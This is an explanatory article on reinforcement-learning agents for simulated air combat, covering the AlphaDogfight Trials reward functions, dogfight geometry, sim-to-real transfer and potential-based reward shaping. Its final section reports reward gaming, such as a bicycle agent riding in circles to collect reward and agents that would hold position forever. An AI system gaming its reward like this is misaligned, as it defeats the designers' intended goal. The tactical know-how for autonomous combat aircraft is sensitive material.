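# Air combat agents trained by reinforcement learning: how rewards shape their tactics and whether the tactics transfer to real flight

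## How a combat agent learns in simulation

An air combat agent is a program that flies an aircraft against an opponent. Traditionally, people wrote these programs by hand. They interviewed fighter pilots, reduced the answers to rules, and coded the rules as a decision tree or a similar structure. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, call this process laborious and warn that the pilots' knowledge can be lost between steps.

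Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. The program starts out behaving more or less at random, fights many simulated engagements, and receives a score at every step for how well it is doing. Training adjusts the program's policy, the function that turns what the agent observes into control commands, to increase the total score. The policy is a neural network in three quarters of the studies that Gorton and colleagues surveyed. Most of those studies were meant to produce better computer opponents for pilots in training simulators. Other projects have used trained policies to control real aircraft, from indoor quadcopters to a modified F-16, and for them it matters a good deal whether what worked in simulation also works in flight.

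### The training loop

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent built for a competition in simulated F-16 dogfights. Its basic loop runs 50 times per simulated second:

1. The simulator gives the policy an observation, a list of numbers. It covers the agent's own position, attitude, speed and fuel, and also the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and remaining health. The numbers are exact, with no sensor noise.
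2. The policy turns the observation into an action, which here means four settings: aileron (roll), elevator (pitch), rudder (yaw) and throttle.
3. The simulator moves both aircraft forward by a fiftieth of a second.
4. The reward function scores the result.
5. A training algorithm stores the experience and adjusts the network's weights, so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more likely.

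The competition's score depended on the weapons engagement zone, the region of range and angle in which a weapon counts as effective. The zone was a cone two degrees wide, reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet ahead of the nose. An opponent inside it at a distance of *d* feet lost (3000 − *d*)/2500 units of health per second, which is 1 unit at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and nothing at 3,000. A policy that moves the controls at random will hardly ever get an opponent into such a narrow cone, and it can't learn without any reward. Pope and colleagues therefore added intermediate rewards, such as one for pointing at the opponent, a technique called reward shaping.

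Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total reward, usually written E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step *t*. The total is an expectation because starting positions and opponents vary, and because the policy picks its actions partly by chance. The discount factor γ, a little below one, makes later rewards count for less, so its value sets how far ahead the policy plans. Pope and colleagues used 0.99. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away then keeps 61% of its weight, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, trained a small interceptor drone at the same rate and raised γ to 0.999 to encourage longer-term planning. With that value, a reward ten seconds away keeps 61% of its weight.

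### Flight dynamics and the need for simulated practice

Step 3 of the loop needs a flight dynamics model, which is software that takes the control settings and the aircraft's current motion, computes lift, drag, thrust and turning moments, and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation an instant later. Many air combat studies use JSBSim, an open-source model with six degrees of freedom, three for movement and three for rotation. The realism makes learning harder. In *ACE*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Greco first trained agents in environments with simplified motion, then moved them to a JSBSim F-16, where controls respond late, have limits and affect one another. Even on the simple task of reaching a fixed point in the sky, agents using a standard algorithm succeeded in 28% of test episodes, and those using versions that also had access to recent observations succeeded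 in 44%.

Some researchers use conventional flight control software to move the aircraft's control surfaces. In *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), the policy chooses changes of heading, altitude and speed, and whether to fire, typically once every 0.4 seconds. The software, called an inner-loop controller, converts these changes into movements of the control surfaces.

Combat agents need an enormous amount of practice. A single training run by Pope and colleagues took tens of thousands of engagements of up to five minutes each, and their slowest networks took a month to train. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two quadcopters against each other, a pursuer carrying a net and an evader, for 2 billion steps of a hundredth of a second. That is about 230 days of continuous flight, which one desktop computer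 simulated in roughly an hour and a half. This much practice would be impractical with real aircraft, especially since policies mostly crash early in training.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the advantages of simulation as safety, low cost, repeatability and running many robots at once, faster than real time. It also notes that a simulator is an approximation, and a policy can earn very high scores by exploiting its errors.

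### Four quantities that describe a dogfight

Suppose two fighters, Red and Blue, are 1,000 metres apart, each flying at 200 metres per second. Red is flying north. Blue is due west of Red, with its nose pointing east, straight at Red's side.

The track angle, between Blue's nose and the line to Red, is zero here. The adverse angle, between Red's tail and the line to Blue, is 90 degrees because Blue is off Red's left wing. The crossing angle, between the two directions of flight, is also 90 degrees.

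The line-of-sight rate is how fast the direction from Blue to Red rotates. Red crosses Blue's view at 200 metres per second from 1,000 metres away, so the line between them rotates at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. Blue's velocity adds nothing at this moment because it points along the line. Van Hamersveld and colleagues give the general formula Ω = (**r** × **v**)/|**r**|², where **r** is the target's relative position and **v** is its relative velocity. The cross product keeps only the motion across the line. At half the distance, the same crossing speed gives twice the rate.

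Now leave Red alone and move Blue around:

| Blue's position and heading | Track angle | Adverse angle | Crossing angle | Line-of-sight rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West of Red, pointing at it | 0° | 90° | 90° | about 11° per second |
| Directly behind, flying north | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| Directly ahead, flying south | 0° | 180° | 180° | 0 |
| West of Red, flying north alongside | 90° | 90° | 0° | 0 |

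A reward that depends on track angle alone gives the same value to three of these rows, because the track angle is zero in each. When Blue is behind Red, Blue can hold its aim and Red cannot shoot back. When they meet head-on, both can shoot. When Blue aims from the side, Red leaves a narrow gun cone almost at once unless Blue turns at 11 degrees per second and keeps tightening the turn as the range falls.

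Older, hand-designed guidance rules also use two of these quantities, and researchers compare trained policies against those rules. Pure pursuit steers to bring the pointing error to zero. Proportional navigation turns at a rate proportional to the line-of-sight rate, because a target that stays at a constant bearing while getting closer is on a collision course.

Names and definitions vary between papers. Track angle is often called antenna train angle, adverse angle is called aspect angle, and crossing angle is called heading crossing angle. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) measures track angle from the aircraft's direction of travel, while Pope and colleagues measure it from the nose. In a hard turn, an aircraft's nose points several degrees away from its path, so the two measurements can differ by more than the width of a two-degree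 gun cone.

### Within and beyond visual range

Red and Blue are fighting within visual range, where pilots can see each other. Gorton and colleagues put the limit at roughly 12 kilometres on a clear day, depending on the size of the aircraft. Beyond that, crews rely on radar and other long-range sensors and fight with missiles. Combat beyond visual range first took place on a large scale in the Vietnam War and has since become the main form of air-to-air engagement, though researchers still study dogfights more.

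Dogfights and beyond-visual-range combat pose different learning problems. A dogfight is mostly continuous steering, with feedback within seconds. Beyond visual range, as Sun and Tan describe it, an aircraft has to save energy, judge whether a radar track is good enough to act on, manage a small stock of missiles, support each missile after launch and evade incoming ones. Many of these decisions are irreversible, and their results appear late.

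Researchers often deliberately separate dogfighting from missile combat. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves missiles out of its dogfights because their range and guidance could make close-range fighting unnecessary. Its weapons engagement zone reaches 3.5 kilometres and spans eight degrees, compared with about 0.9 kilometres and two degrees in the F-16 competition, so wins in the two simulators are not equivalent.

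### Three kinds of transfer

A trained policy can generalise in three distinct ways. It can still fly properly when a real aircraft replaces the flight dynamics model, still work when a camera or radar replaces the simulator's exact numbers, and beat opponents that were absent from its training.

Each question concerns a different part of the loop. Aljalbout and colleagues formalise the first two. Their dynamics gap is the average difference between the next state in the simulator and in reality, given the same state and action. Their perception gap is the difference between simulated and real observations of the same state. They classify simplified models of human behaviour under dynamics, which is reasonable for a robot working near people. In air combat, the opponent needs a separate question because it can change completely while the aircraft and sensors stay the same.

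A pursuer trained against an evasive opponent can do badly against a simpler one. In Gavin and colleagues' simulation of quadcopters in a 40-metre arena, the trained pursuer caught the trained evader 66.5% of the time, much more often than the hand-designed rules did. It caught a hovering target only 20.7% of the time, while pure pursuit caught that target every time. The physics was the same in both tests, and both sides had perfect information. Gavin and colleagues suspect that the pursuer had rarely or never met a stationary target in training, since the evader was always trying to escape.

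A related policy, trained for an 8-metre arena, flew a real quadcopter without further training and caught the evader seven times in a 28-second flight. The evader existed only in software (a "constructive" opponent in military terms), and a motion-capture system supplied the real drone's position 200 times a second. The flight was successful, but it did not test sensing or performance against unfamiliar opponents.

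In a complete system, it is hard to tell which part caused a failure. When van Hamersveld and colleagues first flew their camera-guided interceptor, they could not tell whether unsuccessful attempts were due to the controller or the perception system. They therefore replaced the camera-based perception with a script that used satellite positioning to calculate where a virtual target would appear in the image, and fed that position to the rest of the system. The drone then passed through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within the required 3 metres of a moving one in four of eight.

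Even this separation is imperfect. In two of the other four attempts the drone steered away from the target, probably because the software that estimates the target's range had produced values far outside anything in training. To an observer on the ground, such an error would have looked like a flying problem.

### Reproducing a manoeuvre and winning a fight

Reports of flight tests often say that the aircraft behaved as it did in simulation. This is useful to know, but it is a weaker claim than saying the tactic would win, and researchers measure the two differently. To measure how closely the simulator matches reality, Aljalbout and colleagues describe the offline replay error, which is found by recording a real flight, feeding the same actions to the simulator, and averaging the squared difference between the two sequences of states. To measure whether the policy works, they list the success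 rate, which is the share of trials in which it completes its task. A close match doesn't guarantee success, and a policy that can tolerate the simulator's errors may succeed without a close match.

The interceptor drone's makers report that its flight behaviour "mimics simulation", and the match extends to the faults. The policy waggled the rudder in simulation, and the real aircraft yawed back and forth. In one later flight, the detector picked up a bird or another aircraft, which the operators mistook for the target drone. The policy chased it normally, so the flight successfully reproduced the trained behaviour even though the target was wrong.

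Three of the six engagements with the real target drone counted as interceptions, and both pilots took over at the end to avoid a collision. The policy hit the moving virtual target in four of eight attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The evidence that the policy flies as trained is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how often it succeeds.

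Even if an agent flies a real aircraft as it flew in simulation, concluding that it would win a real fight means assuming that the opponent would react much as the simulated one did, that the agent would know as much about the opponent as it did in simulation, and that the scoring rule matches what a weapon would do. The scoring assumption matters because, as Pope and colleagues say of their agent, it takes no real shots and collects damage points for holding a geometry relative to its opponent.

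Flying a real aircraft does not settle these points either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that one experiment can combine real and simulated parts, as when a real car drives among virtual traffic. In the seven quadcopter catches, likewise, the drone and its radio link were real but the evader was virtual, and the researchers identified the catches afterwards from the flight logs.

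## How angle and gun rewards produce different dogfighting styles

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a simulated F-16 competition called the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2019 and 2020. The teams in the final all flew the same aircraft model under the same scoring rules, but the two best agents fought differently. Heron Systems' agent flew straight at its opponents and kept firing, while Lockheed Martin's tended to break off at close range and manoeuvre for a better position. Pope and colleagues, who built the Lockheed Martin agent, published its reward equations, which explain much of how it fought.

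### The contest and its simulated gun

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution, a programme that aimed to put combat agents into real aircraft. It selected eight teams, from a four-person firm to large defence contractors. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the events for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and ran the contest. At trials in November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents the laboratory had written. The final took three days in August 2020. The agents fought the laboratory's opponents on the first day and one another on the second. On the third, the best four teams played knockout matches of 20 engagements each, and the champion then fought a human F-16 pilot.

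An opponent inside the simulated gun's two-degree cone, at a distance *d* between 500 and 3,000 feet, lost (3000 − *d*)/2500 units of health per second. No bullets were simulated. An agent won if its opponent ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck" that stood in for the ground. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the engagement was a draw.

That formula does not include the adverse angle, so a second of accurate aim from dead ahead did as much damage as a second from behind, even though the opponent could shoot back at an attacker in front of it.

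*An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020) described the weapon in that contest as essentially a laser beam, so pointing straight at the target was enough. Crossing shots are harder with a real gun because bullets take time to arrive, and the pilot has to point ahead of a target that is moving across the view. A 2009 U.S. Air Force training manual calls this lead pursuit.

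### Getting behind the opponent, or just pointing at it

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, consisted of three separately trained policies and a policy selector network that chose among them ten times a second. The control-zone policy tried to get behind the opponent, while the aggressive and conservative shooters tried to catch the opponent in the gun cone from any direction. All three policies earned rewards for hitting the opponent and penalties for being hit or flying too low. The control-zone policy's reward differed from the shooters' mainly in the term that scored position.

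Write θ for the track angle and φ for the adverse angle, each divided by 180 degrees so that it runs from 0 to 1. The control-zone policy's positional reward was

r = (θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1, where S(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(φ − ½))).

S rises smoothly from near 0 when the agent is well behind the opponent's wings, to ½ when it is level with them, to near 1 when it is well ahead of them. With S at 0, the formula reduces to 1 − θ, so an agent behind its opponent earns more, up to +1, as it turns its nose towards the opponent. With S at 1, the θ terms cancel and leave −1, so an agent in front of its opponent can't raise this part of its score by aiming better and has to get behind it instead.

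The shooters had a simpler positional reward, r = −θ^(4/9), which ignores the adverse angle. The two formulas give these values:

| Agent's position and heading | Track angle | Adverse angle | Control-zone reward | Shooters' reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly behind, pointing at the opponent | 0° | 0° | +1 | 0 |
| Off the opponent's wing, pointing at it | 0° | 90° | 0 | 0 |
| Head-on, pointing at the opponent | 0° | 180° | −1 | 0 |
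| Off the opponent's wing, flying alongside | 90° | 90° | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Directly ahead, flying away from the opponent | 180° | 180° | −1 | −1 |

The shooters' formula has a maximum score of zero, which the first three rows all reach. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, which they attribute to the formula leaving out the adverse angle.

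The exponent 4/9 also matters because, being below one, it makes the reward change fastest when the track angle is near zero. Reducing the angle from ten degrees to one raises the shooters' reward by about 0.18, whereas a linear penalty would raise it by 0.05. Since the gun cone reaches only one degree either side of the nose, most of the learning problem lies in those last few degrees.

The control-zone policy could still gain reward by shooting head-on, but its positional term made shooting from behind more rewarding. At 2,000 feet, a hit was worth 3 per step to both the control-zone policy and the conservative shooter. If the agent was on target and the opponent's aim was off, the control-zone policy received 3 − 1 = 2 per step head-on and 3 + 1 = 4 from behind. The conservative shooter received 3 in either position.

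Even a shooter gains from being behind its opponent, because it can fire for longer and the opponent can't fire back. But getting there takes time, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that begins after five seconds of manoeuvring keeps only about 8% of its weight. A shooter with the opponent in front of it therefore has a strong reason to fire at once. The control-zone policy's positional term partly offsets this by rewarding progress towards the opponent's tail during the manoeuvre.

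Two more reward terms governed how the control-zone policy approached. An attacker that closes too quickly from behind will overshoot, flying past the opponent and becoming the target. The policy earned a reward for closing in from behind, but this shrank as the aircraft got closer together. Closing at 250 feet per second was worth 0.25 per step at 2,900 feet and about 0.01 at 1,000 feet. The second term penalised the policy for coming within roughly 800 feet of the opponent from behind. Together these terms favour a position some way back, which is also where pilots put the control zone. Pope and colleagues describe it as a cone extending from the tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000. The Air Force manual for pilots training in the T-38 jet puts it between 2,500 and 4,500 feet.

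These policies differed in their training engagements as well as their rewards, so the rewards may not fully explain their different styles. Half of the control-zone policy's training engagements started from random positions, and the other half started with one aircraft already in the other's gun cone. The shooters trained only on the second kind, so they had much more practice at close exchanges of fire and less at getting into position. The descriptions of style are also informal. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched a few playbacks of each policy, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right. The performance results do fit the descriptions. The aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head offensive starts, and the control-zone policy did better from neutral starts, where neither side has an advantage.

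### Why a position behind the target steadies the aim

Pilots learn to reduce the crossing angle before they fire. According to the Air Force manual, when two fighters approach each other head-on, each pilot aims to do this by using the space between the flight paths to turn early, so that the aircraft are flying in more similar directions when they meet. Neither of the positional rewards above includes the crossing angle, but the control-zone reward limits it indirectly.

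We can explain the difference using three directions: Blue's nose, the line from Blue to Red, and Red's nose. We assume each aircraft flies where its nose points.

The track angle is the angle between Blue's nose and the line from Blue to Red, and the crossing angle is the angle between the two noses. The adverse angle is the angle between Red's tail and the line from Red to Blue. Reversing both directions doesn't change the angle, so it is also the angle between Red's nose and the line from Blue to Red.

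Turning from Blue's nose to the line and then on to Red's nose can't be shorter than turning directly from one nose to the other. Hence

crossing angle ≤ track angle + adverse angle.

The crossing angle is never larger than the sum of the track angle and the adverse angle, so a reward that makes those two small also makes the crossing angle small. If the track angle is 5 degrees and the adverse angle is 20, for example, the crossing angle is at most 25. When Blue points straight at Red, the track angle is zero and the crossing angle equals the adverse angle. A reward for small crossing angles alone would be of little use, because the crossing angle can be small when the other two are large. Two aircraft flying side by side have a crossing angle of zero, but neither can shoot the other.

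The benefit of a small crossing angle is a slower line-of-sight rate. In the general formula, Ω = |**r** × **v**|/|**r**|², Blue's own velocity drops out of the cross product when its nose is on Red, because it then lies along **r**, the line to Red. What remains is the part of Red's velocity that points across the line, V sin(adverse angle), where V is Red's speed. So

Ω = V sin(adverse angle) / d.

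If both aircraft fly at 800 feet per second, 2,000 feet apart, an adverse angle of 90 degrees makes the line of sight rotate at 800/2,000 = 0.4 radians per second, or about 23 degrees per second. At 10 degrees, it rotates at about 4 degrees per second.

If Blue flew straight on, Red would cross the two-degree cone in 0.09 seconds in the 90-degree case and in half a second in the 10-degree case. To keep firing, Blue has to turn as fast as the line of sight rotates. The simulated F-16s could pull 9 g, according to Pressman. At 800 feet per second, a level 9 g turn changes an aircraft's heading by about 21 degrees per second, so Blue could hold its aim only for a moment in the 90-degree case. In the 10-degree case, a turn of about 2 g is enough.

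The sine is also zero at 180 degrees, when the two aircraft meet head-on. Neither moves across the other's view, and each can aim while flying straight. A reward for steady aim alone therefore does not favor attacking from behind over attacking head-on.

A head-on shot and a shot from behind differ in how long they last and whether the opponent can shoot back. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 800 feet per second each close at 1,600 feet per second, so they cross the gun's range, from 3,000 feet down to 500, in about 1.6 seconds. With perfect aim throughout, the contest's formula gives 0.78 units of damage for the pass. An attacker staying 2,000 feet behind its opponent needs about two seconds to do the same damage. Under these rules, a head-on pass was a fast way to do damage, provided that the agent aimed better than its opponent.

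### Crossing and line-of-sight rate in other studies

No published study of gun combat appears to reward a small crossing angle directly, although the literature is large and one may exist. The claim that the control-zone policy reduces its crossing angle before it shoots is an inference from its reward and from descriptions of its behaviour. Pope and colleagues do not report the crossing angle at which their policies fired, and nobody else has published a measurement that would confirm the inference.

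Some studies calculate the crossing angle for another purpose. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the difference between the two aircraft's headings in the agent's observations. A policy can learn to use this difference, but only if some other part of the reward makes it worth using.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques for Noisy Air Combat* (2023) comes closer to a crossing reward. Its agent scores only when the track angle is at most 30 degrees, the adverse angle is under 60 degrees, and the distance is 10 to 100 metres. The score is 1 − (track angle / 30), and the agent loses the same amount when the opponent has that advantage. By the inequality above, the agent can score only when the crossing angle is below 90 degrees, so a head-on pass earns nothing. This rule is easier to read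 than the control-zone reward but gives less guidance, because an agent outside the region gets no signal about which way to go.

Other rewards resemble the shooters'. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) penalises distance and the angle between the aircraft's velocity and the line to the target, and gives a final reward when a missile hits. None of these terms depends on which way the target is facing. An agent improves both distance and angle by flying straight at its opponent, but it gets no final reward if it downs the opponent by ramming it. The shaping reward in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* also combines track angle with distance.

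Line-of-sight rate has been used as a reward in work on missiles. *Integrated and Adaptive Guidance and Control for Endoatmospheric Missiles via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained a missile's guidance in head-on engagements to minimise this rate, which keeps the missile on a collision course. A missile can hit its target without getting behind it, and rewarding a steady line of sight does not train it to get there.

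The goal is the opposite for an aircraft under attack. *Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) rewards the aircraft for increasing the line-of-sight rate when a missile is close, which makes a missile steered by proportional navigation turn harder.

### How the gun reward changed with distance

The two shooters had the same positional reward. They differed in what a hit was worth at each distance, and in how heavily they were penalised for the opponent's hits. The published equations give the following rewards for a step in which the agent's nose is within one degree of the opponent, beside the damage that the contest awarded:

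| Distance (feet) | Contest damage per second | Aggressive shooter's reward per step | Conservative shooter's reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.72 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The conservative shooter earns almost the same reward for a hit anywhere between 1,200 and 2,500 feet. Pope and colleagues say that it gave priority to holding a scoring position even when the points were few. The aggressive shooter earns more by getting closer, and they describe it as taking the most damaging shots at the risk of a counter-attack. But from 2,500 feet down to 1,200, its reward rises only by a factor of about 1.5, while the contest's damage rises by a factor of 3.6.

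Both rewards dropped sharply when the aircraft were less than 1,000 feet apart, although the contest's gun did the most damage at that range. The control-zone policy and the policy selector had the same cut-off. The penalty for the opponent's hits, however, stayed near full strength down to about 400 feet. It also applied when the opponent's nose was within two degrees of pointing at the agent, so an agent could be penalized without losing any health.

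Two aircraft flying head-on, 800 feet apart and both aiming accurately, lose health equally fast in the contest. In training, however, PHANG-MAN's policies received almost no reward for their own hits at that distance and a penalty of 3 or more per step for the opponent's, so the reward favored turning away.

PHANG-MAN did turn away in the final, where it lost to Heron Systems' agent with 4 kills to Heron's 16. In most engagements it did not survive the first head-on exchange, though its opponent often had little health left. Pope and colleagues observed that it seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. PHANG-MAN hit its opponent 7% more often, but from farther away, so each hit did less damage. When it survived the first exchange, it could usually gain and keep an advantageous position.

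Pope and colleagues suspect two other causes. They had given both aircraft ten times the normal health during training, to produce more practice at shooting, which would lead the agent to overvalue surviving for a later pass. They had also left the opponent's health out of the policy's observations, so the agent had no way to detect when one more hit would win. Both explanations are plausible, and the cut-off in the gun reward would encourage the same behavior, though Pope and colleagues do not discuss it. We cannot say how much each cause contributed without retraining the agent.

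### Heron Systems' head-on attacks

Heron's agent, Falco, turned towards its opponent at the start of each engagement, flew directly at it while firing, and swerved away at the last moment. It sometimes came within 100 feet of colliding, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Against the other teams' agents, it scored 213 kills and was destroyed 16 times. DeMay and colleagues attribute its success to aggressive, accurate gun attacks from the front.

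Part of the explanation is how Heron weighed risk. Ben Bell, who co-led the project, said in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and avoiding damage. He said it would take the shot if it estimated a 51% chance of a kill as the two aircraft approached each other.

A simplified calculation shows why equal weights lead to this. Suppose a head-on pass always destroys one of the two aircraft, and the agent wins it with probability *p*. If a kill scores 1, the agent's own loss scores −*w*, and turning away scores 0, the expected score of the pass is *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 1, the agent should attack whenever its chance is better than even. With *w* = 3 it needs a 75% chance, and with *w* = 9 it needs 90%. Bell said that Heron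 could adjust the agent to put more weight on its own safety. A head-on style therefore partly reflects a choice about how much an aircraft is worth, and an air force might choose differently for a cheap drone and a crewed fighter.

Equal weights favour head-on attacks only for an agent that usually wins them, and Falco's aim was very good. Bell told Aviation Week's *DARPA* that Heron had emphasised smooth control and sent commands about 10 times a second, while many competitors seemed to send 50. At the slower rate, he said, the agent had to predict its trajectory for the next three seconds to keep the opponent in the cone. In the matches with Lockheed Martin, the aircraft pointed at each other and both did damage, but Lockheed's nose drifted outside the one-degree limit for fractions of a second, which is when Heron gained its lead. Bell's account of how long each agent stayed on target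 is compatible with Pope and colleagues' account of how close it was at the time.

After the final, Falco fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger". Trevithick (2020), in *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*, identifies him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard and a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. Each of the five engagements started with neither side at an advantage.

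Falco won all five engagements, the first four quickly, with shots as the two aircraft met. It did not rely on frontal shots alone, because when Banger tried to dodge the head-on attack, Falco could turn in behind him more easily than a human opponent would have. In the fifth engagement, Banger changed his approach. He manoeuvred sharply out of the plane of the fight and descended towards the hard deck, where Heron's earlier agents had crashed in almost half of their defensive engagements. Heron had since worked on that weakness, and Falco stayed above the deck and won.

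Five wins against one pilot are weak evidence by themselves, since an agent that wins 60% of its engagements will win five in a row about 8% of the time. But luck is a poor explanation for the difference in gunnery. The commander in The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot* counts 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent and none by the pilot. PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, and it too relied on shots from head-on and from the side.

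### What pilots made of the head-on shots

These shots are against the rules in peacetime training. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), which sets the rules for practice combat, normally requires fighters to stay at least 500 feet apart. It also requires an attacker to stop any gun attack at an adverse angle above 135 degrees inside 9,000 feet. This second rule covers a wide cone ahead of the target, out to three times the range of the contest's gun. The simulator did not enforce these limits, and Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft had routinely broken them.

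Banger thought the rules had shaped his habits. He said he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something, or taking a shot from the front, and that the agent would exploit this. The Navy commander said Navy training also prohibits shots from the front, so most pilots have no practice at them and don't think of them as they approach an opponent. For frontal shots, then, the match compared an agent that had practised them in a very large number of simulated fights with a pilot who had learned to avoid them.

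The training limits would not apply in a real war, and Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take such a shot against a single enemy. Bell argued that a manoeuvre can frighten pilots and still be effective.

Pilots also keep their distance for combat reasons. A pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine, the Center for Public Integrity notes. In describing the contest's scoring, Pope and colleagues list gun damage and falling below the hard deck as ways to lose, but no penalty for debris or near misses. Training under those rules would have given an agent no incentive to avoid either.

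The Navy commander doubted that the shot would often work with a real gun. He estimated that in a normal head-on approach the target is within gun parameters for about three seconds, during which the pilot has to judge the range, the target's plane of motion and how far ahead to aim, while avoiding a collision. He called it a low-probability shot for a human. But he was impressed by how quickly the agent could refine its aim, and expected that it could also take a valid missile shot faster than he could. The agent didn't have to judge how far ahead to aim, because the contest's gun needed no lead. The 5–0 score therefore doesn't show how Falco would have done with bullets that take time to reach the target.

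Javorsek told The Next Web that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered, and that there had been some peculiar behaviour in the engagements. He did not identify a particular fault in the simulator.

Even in a simulator with flawless physics, an agent that aimed better than its opponents could be expected to attack head-on, because the published scoring rule gave full damage from any direction, the gun hit whatever the nose pointed at, and Heron weighted damage given and received equally. Correcting software errors would therefore not necessarily change the tactic, but a more realistic gun or a penalty for near-collisions might. Both agents also always knew exactly where their opponents were, so giving them less precise information might change it too.

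## Helper rewards, outcome rewards and unintended solutions

In training, PHANG-MAN's policies earned reward for flying behind an opponent and for pointing almost at it, though the AlphaDogfight contest awarded nothing for either. Pope and colleagues added these helper terms because an untrained agent would hardly ever score under the contest's own rules. A reward only for winning matches what the designers want, but it gives almost all early engagements the same score, so the training algorithm can't use it to distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

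Most recent air combat rewards therefore combine helper and outcome rewards. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026), for example, combines a reward for eliminating the opponent with a bonus for keeping a good pursuit position behind it. Because the agent maximises the sum of these rewards, it may learn a policy that scores higher but wins less often than another.

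In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. Let Φ, called the potential, be any function that gives each state a number, such as a score for how good a position is. If the bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

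F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

then every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates this with a bicycle on a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, riding one step forward and one step back gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so a bicycle that does this for long enough earns more than one that finishes. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential, with values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 at the four positions, a step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back brings an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back then gives −2, the same as with no bonus.

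The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over a whole engagement. The potential of each intermediate state cancels, because it is added on arrival and subtracted on departure with the same discount. If Φ is zero once the engagement is over, only the starting state's potential remains, and the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change its starting state, so the bonus shifts the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

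A standing bonus, which the agent earns at every step it spends in a good position, does not cancel. Suppose an agent is already behind its opponent and can either win at once, for a reward of 100, or stay there indefinitely. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as the reward for winning.

| Reward | Win now | Hold position indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
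| 100 for winning | 100 | 0 |
| The same, plus 2 per step for holding position | 100 | 200 |
| The same, plus a potential-based bonus with Φ = 50 in this position | 50 | −50 |

With the standing bonus, the agent does better by never finishing. The potential-based bonus instead subtracts 50 − 0.99 × 50 = 0.5 for each step the agent holds position, for a discounted total of 50, and subtracts the whole 50 at once when it wins. The difference between holding position and winning is therefore still 100, as it was with no bonus.

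Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A standing bonus can still be harmless if it is small enough. In the example above, winning would remain the better choice with any bonus below 1 per step.

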